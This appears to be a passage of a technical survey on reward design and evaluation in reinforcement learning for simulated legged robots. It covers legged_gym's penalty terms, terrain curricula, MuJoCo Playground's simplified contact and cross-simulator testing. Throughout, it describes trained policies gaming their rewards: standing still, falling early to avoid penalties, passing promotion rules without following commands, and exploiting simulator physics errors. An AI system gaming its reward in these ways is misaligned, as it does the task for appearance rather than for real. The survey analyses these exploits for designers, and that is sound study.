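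HumanoidBench's walking reward would be even less likely to prevent such movements. Only the weak effort term restrains the arms, and it averages over all 61 actuators. The stair task restricts posture somewhat more tightly by multiplying the reward by a term for each foot, which is 1 when the head is at least 1.2 metres above that foot. A robot that rolled up the stairs, as TD-MPC2's humanoid did in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, would lose most of its reward on every turn, and the episode would end once its torso was nearly horizontal. But a robot that climbed upright with flailing arms could still pass.

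## Legged robots trained on GPUs: many penalties and harder terrain

HumanoidBench's walking reward barely restrains the arms. Violent movements are harmless in simulation but can damage a real robot, so engineers who plan to run a policy on hardware subtract reward for many unwanted features of the motion. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) combined such penalties with ground that becomes harder as the robot improves. The researchers trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics, to follow velocity commands across slopes, stairs and obstacles. Other developers later built software on their code, legged_gym.

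### Thousands of robots in one simulation

Most earlier simulators ran on a computer's central processor, while the policy network trained on a graphics processor, or GPU. Copying data between the two could take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own calculations. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym avoids the copying by running both the simulation and the training on the GPU. Its physics engine, PhysX, simulates thousands of robots at once. One round of training has three steps:

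1. Each of 4,096 robots acts 24 times, at intervals of 0.02 seconds, which produces 98,304 samples.
2. The learning algorithm, PPO, updates the shared policy from these samples.
3. The robots continue from where they were, except that any robot that falls or reaches the 20-second limit starts a new episode.

Over 1,500 rounds, the robots practise for a combined total of about 34 days of simulated time. Training takes less than 20 minutes, compared with 82 to 120 hours for earlier methods that also used terrain measurements.

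Rudin and colleagues saved some of that time by simplifying contact. The robots share one large terrain but pass through each other, and each robot has contact shapes only for its feet, lower legs, knees and main body.

Fast training also made rewards with many hand-tuned terms practical. An engineer who gets a result in 20 minutes can watch the gait, adjust a term's weight and train again many times a day.

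### Nine reward terms

The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The two tracking terms use the function φ(x) = exp(−|x|²/0.25), which is 1 when the error x is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

| Term | Formula | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | φ(commanded − actual horizontal velocity) | 1 | Follow the commanded speed and direction |
| Turn tracking | φ(commanded − actual turning rate) | 0.5 | Turn as commanded |
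| Vertical motion | −(vertical speed)² | 4 | Stop the body bouncing |
| Roll and pitch | −(roll and pitch rates)² | 0.05 | Stop the body rocking |
| Joint motion | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint speeds)² | 0.001 | Stop jerky or needlessly fast leg movements |
| Torque | −(joint torques)² | 0.00002 | Stop the motors straining |
| Action change | −(change in target joint angles)² | 0.25 | Stop trembling |
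| Collisions | −number of collisions | 0.001 | Stop knees and shins hitting things and feet hitting the fronts of steps |
| Foot air time | sum of (time in the air − 0.5 s) over the feet | 2 | Replace short, shuffling steps with longer ones |

The software multiplies every weight by the 0.02 seconds between actions. Perfect tracking therefore earns 1.5 points per simulated second, or 30 points in a full episode, not counting the other terms.

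Squaring penalises large movements disproportionately. If the body bounces with a peak vertical speed of 0.5 metres per second, the penalty averages 0.5 points per second, a third of the tracking reward. At half that peak speed, the average penalty falls to 0.125 points per second.

The action-change penalty mainly penalizes fast movements. Suppose a joint's target swings 0.3 radians to each side twice a second, as it might in a walk. If the penalty uses the change from one action to the next, a tremble of only 0.05 radians to each side, reversing at every action, receives a penalty about 3.5 times as large as the swing does.

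Some of the published weights are puzzling. If all 12 joints swing as in that walk, a weight of 0.001 makes the acceleration penalty alone about 13 points per second, nine times the maximum reward for tracking. The robots probably trained with a much smaller weight. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), which uses a similar reward for another four-legged robot, sets it at 0.00000025. The published collision weight seems too small, because a robot that has one collision at every step of an episode loses only 0.02 points out of 30.

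The reward terms are added, not multiplied as in the Control Suite's humanoid tasks, so good command tracking can make up for some ugly movement, to a degree that depends on the weights.

### The reward for standing still

A robot that ignores a slow command loses little tracking reward. If the command is 0.3 metres per second and the robot stands still, the squared error is 0.09 and the tracking term is exp(−0.09/0.25), or about 0.70. The table compares this scale of 0.25 with the much smaller 0.005 that *Around the World* (2026) uses for a 270-gram four-legged robot.

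| Commanded speed | Share kept by standing still, scale 0.25 | Scale 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 96% | 14% |
| 0.3 m/s | 70% | 0% |
| 0.5 m/s | 37% | 0% |
| 1 m/s | 2% | 0% |

If the 0.3 m/s command includes no turning, the motionless robot also gets the full reward for turn tracking, so it earns 80% of the combined tracking reward. Walking perfectly would add only 0.3 points per second. If the penalties for walking exceed that, standing still earns more reward overall.

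In *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards of tracking linear and angular velocities*, the GitHub user RainJCloude described training Solo12, a small four-legged robot, in an early version of Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym. The reward functions had been written for ANYmal. After falling several times, the robot tended to stand still. Another user suggested that the penalties for moving might be too high compared with the tracking reward. This is plausible, since Rudin and colleagues had to reduce the torque penalty when they moved from ANYmal to the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much.

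A narrower scale reduces the reward for standing still but gives an untrained robot little to learn from. With a scale of 0.005 and a command of 0.3 metres per second, a robot that speeds up from rest to 0.1 metres per second still receives almost no reward. An Isaac Lab extension described in SJTU MVASL Robotics' *curriculum utils* therefore starts with a wide tracking function and narrows it in stages as the robot improves.

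Hard terrain can also lead a robot to stop. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, trained a 90-centimetre humanoid in Isaac Lab and found that it tended to halt in front of stepping stones and narrow beams to avoid falling. With the exponential tracking reward alone, it never crossed. They added a bonus of 1.5 that the robot receives whenever its forward speed is between 30% and 150% of the command. The robot can therefore slow down to climb and still receive the full bonus, but it gets no bonus if it stops.

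Advice on preventing such exploits can be wrong. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to software derived from legged_gym, recommends multiplying forward speed by a variable called "is_moving" to require "active stepping". But the sample code sets this variable from the commanded speed, not from the robot's movement, so a robot that slid forward without stepping would still collect the full reward.

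### Rewarding arrival instead of speed

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, argued that velocity tracking forces a robot to trade off the task against the penalties. A robot that slows down before a jump loses tracking reward even if that is the right choice. They replaced the velocity command with a target position and a six-second time limit, and gave the task reward only in the last second. Until then the robot could choose its own path and speed, so it could reduce penalties without giving up any task reward.

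With the new reward, ANYmal crossed much harder terrain with a 95% success rate. It jumped gaps of up to 1.2 metres and climbed steps of 0.4 metres, compared with 0.15 and 0.22 metres for a robot trained to track velocity.

The change also created two new exploits. When the rewarded period at the end was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, and would have crashed on hardware. The robot also learned to wait and then sprint, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, a penalty five seconds away has 8% of the weight of an immediate one. Rudin and colleagues lengthened the rewarded period and added a penalty for moving at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. A robot could still avoid this penalty by pacing slowly back and forth, but it would then incur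 the ordinary penalties for walking.

### Why falling early can pay

When penalties outweigh the tracking reward, a longer episode produces a lower return. Suppose an untrained robot earns 0.3 points per second for tracking and loses 2 points per second to penalties. Its return is −34 if it stays up for 20 seconds but −0.85 if it falls after half a second, so it does best by falling as soon as it can, like Irpan's agent that walked out of bounds. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates the problem on a simulated pendulum, where ending the episode early became a false optimum once rewards could be negative.

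A forum post, *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, describes a home-made robot in Isaac Lab whose training fits this pattern. The return rose from a very low value to around zero while the average episode became extremely short. The robot thrashed its legs and hit the ground at once. An error in its body model could also have made it collapse, so the figures don't prove that it learned to fall.

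LeggedGym-Ex prevents the problem by adding up all the reward terms and replacing a negative total with zero, a setting its *legged robot config* lists as on by default. No step can then lower the return, so a robot never gains by ending the episode. Once it finds a movement with a positive total, staying up longer increases the return. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses the same floor of zero in a Unitree Go1 task.

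However, clipping means that further penalties make no difference once the total is below zero, so a robot that thrashes violently gets the same reward as one that thrashes a little less. A skilled robot could benefit by concentrating its rough movements in fewer steps. A robot that tracks perfectly, with penalties averaging 1.2 points per second, gets 0.3 points per second if the penalties are spread evenly. If the same penalties all fall in a fifth of its steps, it gets nothing on those steps and 1.5 points per second on the rest, for an average of 1.2. Nobody seems to have measured whether robots learn to do this.

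Where the lower limit is set also matters. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) clips the reward to between −50 and 50. Ordinary steps can still earn negative rewards, so the clipping doesn't remove the incentive to fall.

Another option is to penalize falling. According to modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, a copy of Isaac Lab's settings for the Unitree H1, the penalty's weight is −200, which comes to −4 points if each action lasts 0.02 seconds. That makes staying up slightly better for the robot that loses 1.7 points per second. It would lose 34 points over a full episode, but with a discount factor of 0.99, those losses count as only about 3.4 points. If it lost more than 2 points per second, falling would again be better.

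Designers can also keep the penalties small until the robot can stand. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) increase the penalty weights as episodes become longer, and add a reward for every time step the robot stays up. Like the Hopper's health bonus, that reward also goes to a robot that stands still. mjlab's *Curriculum* describes a similar method that phases in penalties according to the number of training steps.

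As in the Control Suite, reaching the time limit doesn't count as a failure. Rudin and colleagues add the reward the algorithm predicts the robot would have earned if the episode had continued, which raised total reward by about 10 to 20%.

### Moving up to harder ground

Rudin and colleagues found that robots had to learn on easy ground first. Their terrain consists of squares 8 metres wide, arranged by type and difficulty. Stairs begin with 5-centimetre steps and end with 20-centimetre ones, and slopes increase from 0 to 25 degrees. Each robot starts in the middle of a square, and its next starting place depends on how far it gets:

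- If it walks past the border of its square, it moves up a level.
- If it covers less than half the distance that its commanded speed requires, it moves down a level.
- If it completes the highest level, it moves to a random one, so that it keeps practising on easier ground.

At a commanded speed of 0.3 metres per second, the robot should cover 6 metres in 20 seconds. It moves down to easier terrain if it covers less than 3 metres, and up to harder terrain if it crosses the border, which is at least 4 metres away.

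A robot can meet the promotion rule without following its command. Suppose a robot is commanded to walk forwards at 0.3 metres per second but walks sideways at 0.25. It travels 5 metres and moves up, although it earns only 54% of the velocity-tracking reward, less than the 70% it would earn by standing still. A robot that follows a command of 0.15 metres per second perfectly covers only 3 metres, so it can never move up.

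The robot receives no reward for promotion, so training does not steer it toward promotion. The rule is a fault in the training schedule, and also in the evaluation if someone reads a robot's level as a measure of its skill. Rudin and colleagues' final test had a similar gap, because it counted a crossing as a success if the robot's main body touched nothing. On slopes steeper than 25 degrees, the robots could no longer climb, but they still had moderate success going down by sliding.

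Later rules depend more on the command. *TactileStep* (2026) moves humanoids to harder or easier terrain according to how well they track velocity. If a designer measured tracking with the 0.25 scale and required 65% of the tracking reward, a motionless robot commanded to move at 0.3 metres per second would pass. Chen and colleagues require both good tracking and a path longer than half a square. They measure the whole path instead of the straight-line distance because the command can change direction during an episode. A robot could cover the required distance by walking in circles, but the tracking condition makes it much harder to pass that way. They also send 10% of robots to a random level at each reset so that every level stays in use.

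*Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) warns that policies can also overfit to the nearly fixed patterns of artificial stairs and blocks in their training terrain. Its method chooses routes across irregular terrain to match the robot's current ability. When robots approached the same type of obstacle from different directions, this method improved success by up to 39.74% over a hand-made curriculum. A robot that reaches the highest level on stairs can therefore still fail when it approaches them at an angle.

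*Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the promotion rules and chooses tasks based on how the robot's reward is changing. This reduces hand-tuning, but an exploit that raises the reward would also count as progress.

Comparisons between curricula depend on how the experimenters define success. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports a failure rate on difficult terrain of 4.81% with its curriculum and 6.19% with one based on learning progress. An episode counted as a success if it lasted 40 seconds without the robot's torso touching anything. The lower rate shows that the robots fell less often, but a robot that stood still for 40 seconds would also have succeeded.

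### Dragged feet and other gaps in the terms

Rudin and colleagues' robots always learned to trot, but they often dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low. None of the nine reward terms directly penalises a sliding foot or an odd body height. The researchers had to tune the terms' weights to get a gait they could use on the real robot.

Many later rewards penalise foot slip, which is the speed of a foot while it touches the ground. In *Around the World*, the penalty for a foot that drags at 0.2 metres per second is a tenth of the maximum reward for forward speed. Isaac Lab's version for the H1 counts a foot as touching only when the contact force exceeds 1 newton, so it does not penalise a foot that brushes the floor more lightly.

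Slip is also one of the penalties in mjlab, a training framework that combines Isaac Lab's way of building tasks with a GPU version of MuJoCo. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) report in *mjlab* that its velocity-tracking reward produced a natural running gait on the Unitree G1, both in simulation and on the real robot. They support this with video but give no measurements of the gait.

The first version of mjlab measured foot height from a fixed zero level instead of from the ground below the foot. This affected several terms that depend on how high a foot lifts. A foot dragging along a 20-centimetre step would have counted as lifted 20 centimetres. According to mjlab's *Changelog*, the developers corrected this in March 2026 with a sensor that measures the foot's clearance above the terrain.

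The same release closed a gap in collision detection. Each action covers several physics steps, and a contact that began and ended between two checks could go unnoticed. A leg that vibrated against another could therefore have avoided some of the penalty. The sensors now record contact forces at every physics step.

A reward term that encourages long steps can also distort a gait. In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a robot swung its legs for too long at low speeds, probably because it was collecting the air-time reward while keeping the times of its four feet similar. LeggedGym-Ex gives its air-time reward only when the commanded speed is above 0.2 metres per second, which at least removes the incentive to step in place.

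A poorly designed energy penalty can reward a robot for exploiting errors in the simulated physics. A motor's mechanical power is its torque multiplied by its joint's speed, and it is negative when the motor acts as a brake. If the penalty equals the power, braking earns reward. With correct physics, the robot would gain little this way, because its motors would first have to supply most of the energy they later absorb. But if contact errors add energy each time a foot lands, the robot can absorb that energy and earn reward repeatedly. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalizes the absolute value of the work for this reason. The contact errors remain, but the robot no longer earns reward by absorbing the energy they add.

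### Saving energy without choosing a weight

The right weight for an energy penalty depends on the task. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) trained the Control Suite's dog with several weights. A weight of 0.1 worked well for walking but made the dog crawl in the running task.

Their method, PEGrad, eliminates the weight. At each update, it calculates one change to the policy that would increase the task reward and another that would save energy. It removes the part of the second change that would affect the reward, then combines the two. Suppose a policy had two adjustable numbers and only the first affected the reward. If the energy-saving change lowered the first number by 3 and raised the second by 4, PEGrad would keep only the change to the second. It also caps the energy-saving change at the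 size of the reward change.

Across tasks from the Control Suite and HumanoidBench, policies trained with PEGrad used 64% less energy on average than those from standard training, with similar returns. Peri and colleagues measured energy as the sum of the absolute torques. But the method can't correct a faulty task reward. If the reward allows a cheetah to run on its back, PEGrad may only teach it to do so with less effort.

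An energy penalty added by hand also depends on the software calculating energy correctly. Until April 2026, mjlab's penalty for electrical power was wrong for any motor with a gear ratio other than 1. An engineer who had tuned the penalty's weight on a robot with such motors would have had to retune it after the fix.

### When every laboratory has its own reward

Laboratories have adapted these terms to their own robots, and the results differ widely. The table compares three rewards for four-legged robots. The second column gives the share of the maximum tracking reward that a robot receives for standing still when commanded to move at 0.3 metres per second without turning. The third gives the unweighted air-time term when a foot lands after 0.3 seconds in the air.

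| Reward | Kept by standing still | Air time of 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | 80% | −0.2 |
| *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) | 87% | +0.125 |
| *Around the World* | 33% | 0 |

The same step thus loses reward in one laboratory and earns it in another. The penalties vary as well. *Bridge the Gap* weights squared torque ten times as heavily as Rudin and colleagues do, but velocity tracking only twice as heavily. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) includes a base-height term with a weight of −20, which Rudin and colleagues do not use. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* gives its largest weight to a term for the timing of the feet, so its reward specifies a gait, which the 2021 reward did not.

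Some of this variety is necessary. The speeds that suit a 270-gram robot are too slow for ANYmal, and Rudin and colleagues had to add a reward for standing on one foot to get the two-legged robot Cassie to walk. But the variety puts different papers' returns on different scales, so a higher return may come from a better algorithm, a weaker penalty or an easier command. Returns can mislead even within one laboratory, because the terrain curriculum moves a robot to harder ground as it improves, and its return is lower there. Rudin and colleagues had to switch off the curriculum to compare training settings by total reward.

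Engineers usually tune the reward weights by watching the gaits that one algorithm produces. The reward may not suit another algorithm, so comparing the two on it favours the one it was tuned for. Seo and colleagues saw abrupt arm movements when they trained FastTD3 with a reward tuned for PPO. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), by contrast, PPO did worse than TD3 and SAC when all three used the same reward. TD3 and SAC learned to sprint about 100 metres in 10 seconds, while PPO reached only about 60 metres and took shorter strides.

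A reward with fewer terms may transfer more easily between robots and algorithms. Humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* uses fewer than ten and keeps them nearly identical for two robots and three algorithms. Its learning curves plot only the velocity-tracking reward, so changing the penalty weights doesn't directly alter the reported score. However, the curves don't show how rough the movements were.

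Tuning a reward can also hide a fault in the body model. If a robot shakes on hardware, an engineer may increase the smoothness penalty when the cause is a poor simulation of the motors. Menlo, a company that builds humanoids, reports in *reinforcement learning reward design* that changing the reward was not enough to make its walking policy work on the real robot. The company also had to make the simulated motors, timing and observations more realistic.

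*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) criticises how much work it takes to choose so many reward terms and weights, and trains legged robots with both rewards and constraints. A constraint can be a limit in physical units, such as a maximum torque in newton-metres. Other laboratories can check this limit on their own robots, whereas a torque weight of 0.00002 has no meaning without the rest of the reward.

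## MuJoCo Playground: simplified contact and tests in a second simulator

Rudin and colleagues trained their legged robots in PhysX. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) brought similarly fast training to MuJoCo by using MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on GPUs and similar chips. Playground includes 26 tasks from the Control Suite, though none of the dog tasks, and further tasks for eight legged robots, including the Unitree Go1 and G1. Most of the Control Suite tasks train in under ten minutes on one GPU. Part of that speed comes from simplified physics, which could give an agent forces or movements that a fuller simulation would not allow.

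### What the developers simplified

Contact takes up much of the computing time. MJX has to fix the size of its calculations before it runs, so the time depends on how many contacts could occur, not on how many do. If 20 body parts can all touch one another, all 190 pairs add to the computing time, even when only the feet are on the ground. The table compares Playground's limits for four Control Suite bodies with ordinary MuJoCo, whose solver defaults come from MuJoCo's *XML Reference*.

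| Body | Solver iterations | Line-search iterations | Pairs of shapes | Contact points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo default | 100 | 50 | no limit | no limit |
| Cheetah | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Hopper | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Walker | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Humanoid | unchanged | unchanged | 8 | 8 |

The solver calculates contact forces. Each iteration improves its estimate, and a line search determines how far each iteration moves the estimate. The last two columns show the limits on how many pairs of each kind MJX checks for contact and how many contact points of each type it passes to the solver.

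The default of 100 iterations is an upper limit, and ordinary MuJoCo stops earlier if the answer is accurate enough, so the cut to 4 is smaller in practice than it looks. According to MuJoCo's guide to MJX, the usual method often needs only one iteration.

Playground's walker also has a time step of 0.005 seconds, twice the 0.0025 in a copy of the original file on Hugging Face. The humanoid's step is 0.005 seconds too, but this is probably not an increase, since Debian's *humanoid.xml*, which is based on the suite's humanoid, has the same value.

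The developers changed contact most in the joystick tasks, in which a legged robot follows velocity commands. They kept collision shapes only for the feet. Tasks such as getting up after a fall use a fuller set of simple shapes.

### How an agent could use the errors

When a foot lands, the solver has to calculate all the contact forces together, because a push on one foot changes the load on the other. It starts from the previous step's forces, which are a poor guess at the moment of landing. If it stops after two iterations, the forces may still have the wrong size or direction. Suppose the error pushes a 40-kilogram body forward with an extra 200 newtons for one step of 0.005 seconds. The body gains 0.025 metres per second. One such error hardly matters, but an agent that learned to produce it at four landings a second would gain 0.1 metres per second every second, with no work from its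 motors.

The guide to MJX recommends lowering the iteration limits until the simulation is only just stable, on the grounds that accurate forces matter less in reinforcement learning, where engineers often vary the physics at random during training. This variation discourages a gait that works at only one value of friction, but it wouldn't discourage one that gains energy at every value. A stable simulation can still add a little energy at each landing. mjlab, the later framework by Zakka and colleagues, checks for infinite or undefined numbers and saves the preceding states for replay, but a small, steady energy gain would pass that check.

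A longer time step lets a foot sink further into the ground, without resistance, before the engine detects the overlap and pushes it back out. At 2 metres per second, a foot travels 5 millimetres in the walker's original time step and 1 centimetre in Playground's. If the contact behaved like a simple spring, the energy it returned would grow with the square of the depth, so doubling the time step could quadruple the energy the simulation wrongly adds. MuJoCo's contacts include damping, which absorbs some or all of that energy.

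A longer time step also limits how hard the ground can be. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* that MuJoCo softens contact, and that simulating hard contact realistically requires stiff settings. By default, MuJoCo keeps a contact's response time from falling below two time steps so that the simulation stays stable. Doubling the walker's time step raises that minimum from 0.005 to 0.01 seconds, which softens any contact set to respond faster than 0.01 seconds.

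The limits on contacts could let a limb pass through the floor. A cheetah sliding on its back may have more than four body parts near the ground. If MJX leaves one leg out of the contact calculation, that leg can swing forward through the floor without friction. If MJX includes the leg again, it has to push the leg out of the floor, and the agent might use that push to move forward. The cheetah's reward depends only on speed, so it would not discourage this. The hopping task's reward also requires the torso to be high enough, so a hopper that collapsed and sank into the floor would earn nothing.

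With collision shapes only on the feet, a robot's legs can pass through each other, and its shin can pass through a bump that would trip a real robot. The guide to MJX justifies a similar simplification for the Gym Humanoid on the same grounds as ManiSkill's programmers, that the episode ends anyway when the body falls. That argument is weaker for Playground's joystick tasks, where an episode ends only if the robot turns upside down. A Go1 could sink until its knees were below the floor without ending the episode, although penalties for unusual joint positions discourage this.

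Zakka and colleagues report no gait that depends on these errors, and several of their walking policies also worked on real robots. The evidence that contact errors distort scores comes from other tasks. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, an October 2026 audit of robot arm benchmarks, found that overlapping objects could fly apart. A scripted controller that knew every object's exact position failed in 22 attempts to put a can in a basket, and in 16 of them the can shot away. When the researchers replayed the attempts with a limit on the engine's correction for overlaps, 13 succeeded. The fault lowered the score in this case, but agents can also benefit from such faults. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) reports that agents completed tasks with physically implausible objects by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

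Fast training doesn't always require these cuts. In MuJoCo's timings, a GPU running MJX simulated a single humanoid at 950,000 steps per second, while ordinary MuJoCo reached 1.8 million on a 64-core CPU. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept the physics on the CPU and used the GPU only for learning. With algorithms that can learn while new data comes in, it trained 3 to 10 times faster than GPU-based systems on the same computer. MuJoCo Warp, a newer GPU version of the engine, also reduces the need for low iteration limits. According to its guide, the solver can stop once every parallel simulation has an accurate answer, and too low a limit can make the simulation inaccurate or unstable.

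### HumanoidBench's reaching policies

In HumanoidBench, Sferrazza and colleagues trained reaching policies with simplified contact and then ran them in a fuller model. They trained the policies in MJX on a version of the H1 without its dexterous hands, in which the only possible contact was between the feet and the ground. They simplified the body because simulating all its collision shapes would have cancelled most of the GPU's advantage.

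The one-handed policy trained for 2 billion steps in 36 hours across 32,768 simulations, or about 15,400 steps per second. DreamerV3 trained at about 58 steps per second in the full model, although much of the difference comes from the learning algorithm. The two-handed policy trained for 4 billion steps in 60 hours.

In the simplified model, the robot could reach a point on its other side by moving an arm through its chest. The two-handed policy could also pass one arm through the other. In the full model, the contact shapes would block these movements, and the collision might knock the robot over. The full model also adds the weight of the hands.

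Sferrazza and colleagues report that both policies transferred to the full model in ordinary MuJoCo. The robot's success at pushing a box suggests that the one-handed policy didn't rely much on moving through its own body. But they give no success rates for reaching before and after the change. They also limited the targets to the robot's workspace, and the policy that chose the targets could learn to avoid awkward ones. Random pushes during training may have helped the robot cope with unexpected contact.

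Switching between MJX and MuJoCo tested the simplified body more than the physics engine, because the two use the same algorithms apart from a few differences, such as how they detect collisions between complex shapes. If MuJoCo's contact model contains an error, a policy could exploit it in both simulators.

### Running a policy in a different engine

Researchers can look for errors in the physics engine itself by running a trained policy in a different engine. They load the same robot, match the friction and motor settings as closely as they can, and do not train the policy further. A policy that moves forward by vibrating a foot at a frequency that happens to add energy in PhysX will probably stop moving in MuJoCo, which calculates contact differently.

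*Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) tested several algorithms on the same tasks in different engines. Agents transferred well between engines in some tasks, and their success depended on the task rather than the algorithm. Good transfer on one benchmark task is therefore weak evidence that scores on another are sound.

Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) built this kind of test into their training software, *Humanoid-Gym*. They trained two humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall, in Isaac Gym, which uses the PhysX engine, and then ran the policies in MuJoCo. The robots crossed both flat and uneven ground. The uneven ground differed considerably from the training terrain, so the test covered new terrain as well as a new physics engine.

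Gu and colleagues also adjusted MuJoCo to match the real robot. When they commanded a leg to swing back and forth, the simulated and real joints followed nearly identical paths. In their plots of five seconds of walking, knee and ankle movements in MuJoCo were closer to the real robot's than those in Isaac Gym. This makes MuJoCo more useful as a second test for these robots. However, they report no success rates or returns for either engine, so their results don't show how much a score changes after switching from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo.

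Training in Isaac Gym and testing in MuJoCo has since become common, and *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) describes it as established practice. *GBC* (2025) reports that a G1 policy worked in MuJoCo and concludes that it was not overfitted to Isaac Sim, another NVIDIA simulator. For the movements tested, this is reasonable evidence that the gait doesn't depend entirely on Isaac Sim's errors. The policy could still benefit from them to a smaller degree, which only a comparison of scores would show.

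### Scores after the switch

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simulated G1 robots to copy 14 recorded movements, then measured how often they succeeded in MuJoCo, a simulator not used in training. An attempt failed if the average error in the positions of the body parts exceeded half a metre at any moment. Training in the simulators Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis raised the success rate in MuJoCo by 52.8% over training in Isaac Sim alone. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, policies trained only in Isaac Sim must have failed in at least a third of their attempts.

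A failure in MuJoCo doesn't prove that a policy exploited a fault in Isaac Sim. The policy may have learned timings that suited one simulated robot. A robot that kept its balance but drifted off course could also fail.

A difference between engines may also be chance. *PhySA* tested a reward for smoother movement on the Gym Humanoid. In one MuJoCo run, joint acceleration fell by 59.5% compared with ordinary training. Three further MuJoCo runs averaged a reduction of only 7.2%, and three in Isaac averaged 2.2%, neither of which was statistically significant. Someone who compared only the first run with the Isaac runs could have attributed the difference to the engine, even though the large reduction didn't hold up in MuJoCo either.

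Researchers can narrow down the cause of a drop by staying in the original engine and changing one setting at a time, as the audit of robot arm benchmarks did. For example, they could run a Playground walker with the original time step and 100 solver iterations. If it slowed down sharply, its speed probably depended on the less accurate settings. They could also compare the energy of the simulated body, which MuJoCo can record, with the work done by its motors. Testing a finished policy takes far fewer steps than training it, so accurate settings are much more practical for testing.

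### Faults that a second engine cannot reveal

A policy that exploits the reward can score equally well in both engines. If a robot keeps 70% of its velocity-tracking reward by ignoring a slow command and standing still, it will do so in any engine where it can stand. Errors in the reward code also go unnoticed if the researchers use the same code for both tests. For example, mjlab at first measured foot height from a fixed level instead of the ground, which would have given the same wrong reward in PhysX.

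The engines may also share a physics error. *ComplexMimic* (2026) reports a "cross-simulator" success rate of 76.9% for policies trained in Isaac Gym and tested in Isaac Lab, compared with 61.2% and 54.8% for two earlier methods. Both simulators use PhysX, so a gait that exploited an error in PhysX could still pass the test. Training in several simulators has the same weakness. Two of the three that Lei and colleagues combined use PhysX, so if each supplied a third of the training, an exploit that worked only in PhysX would still earn extra reward in two thirds of it.

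Faults in the body model can also carry over to a second simulator. If a researcher copies a robot with collision shapes only on its feet into another engine, its legs will pass through each other there too. Switching to a fuller body model, as HumanoidBench does, is a better test for this kind of fault.

A second simulator can, however, reveal mistakes in how software loads a body. Until April 2026, some of mjlab's motor types overwrote a joint's friction and its motor's added inertia with zero unless the user set them. A gait that relied on frictionless joints might fail in another simulator that read the original values from the same file. mjlab's users need separate software for such a test because its developers chose to support only MuJoCo Warp, partly to make the physics easier to inspect.

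## Return, threshold or success rate: what the suites count

Lei and colleagues could compare training in different simulators because they used one success rate throughout. Comparing results across benchmarks is harder because they measure different things. *WIMLE* gives results for three suites on scales that look alike. A score of 0.9 means 90% of the maximum return in the Control Suite, but success in 90% of trials in MyoSuite. In HumanoidBench, it means an average return 90% of the way from a random policy's return to the success threshold.

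| Measure | Example | Best possible value | What a good value establishes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded return | Gym's HalfCheetah | No fixed limit | High average speed | The gait |
| Bounded return | Control Suite | 1,000 | The body met the reward's conditions for most of the episode | Anything the reward omits |
| Return against a threshold | HumanoidBench | Pass | The average return is above a chosen line | How many trials ended in a fall |
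| Distance | Learning to Run | No fixed limit | The body travelled far | Strained joints, a fall at the end |
| Tracking error | Robots that follow velocity commands | 0 | The body moved as commanded | Rough or wasteful movement |
| Terrain level | Rudin and colleagues' curriculum | Hardest level | The robot got across ground of that difficulty | Whether it followed its command |
| Success rate | MyoSuite's hand tasks | 100% | How often the body met the condition | How it met the condition |
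| Success rate, then effort | MyoChallenge 2025 | 100%, with little effort | The same, with muscle effort separating close teams | Strange movements that need little effort |

### Two controllers, several rankings

Suppose two controllers control the same simulated robot in trials of up to 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, with a target speed of 2 metres per second. The first runs at 3 metres per second but falls after five seconds in a fifth of its trials. The second moves at 1.8 metres per second and never falls.

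The unbounded reward for each step is the speed. The bounded reward is half the speed, capped at 1. The success threshold is an average bounded return of 700. A trial counts as a success if the robot is still upright after 20 seconds and has covered at least 20 metres.

| Measure | Fast controller | Slow controller | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded return | 2,550 | 1,800 | Fast |
| Average distance | 51 m | 36 m | Fast |
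| Bounded return | 850 | 900 | Slow |
| Speed error while upright | 1 m/s | 0.2 m/s | Slow |
| Average return above 700 | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Success rate | 80% | 100% | Slow |

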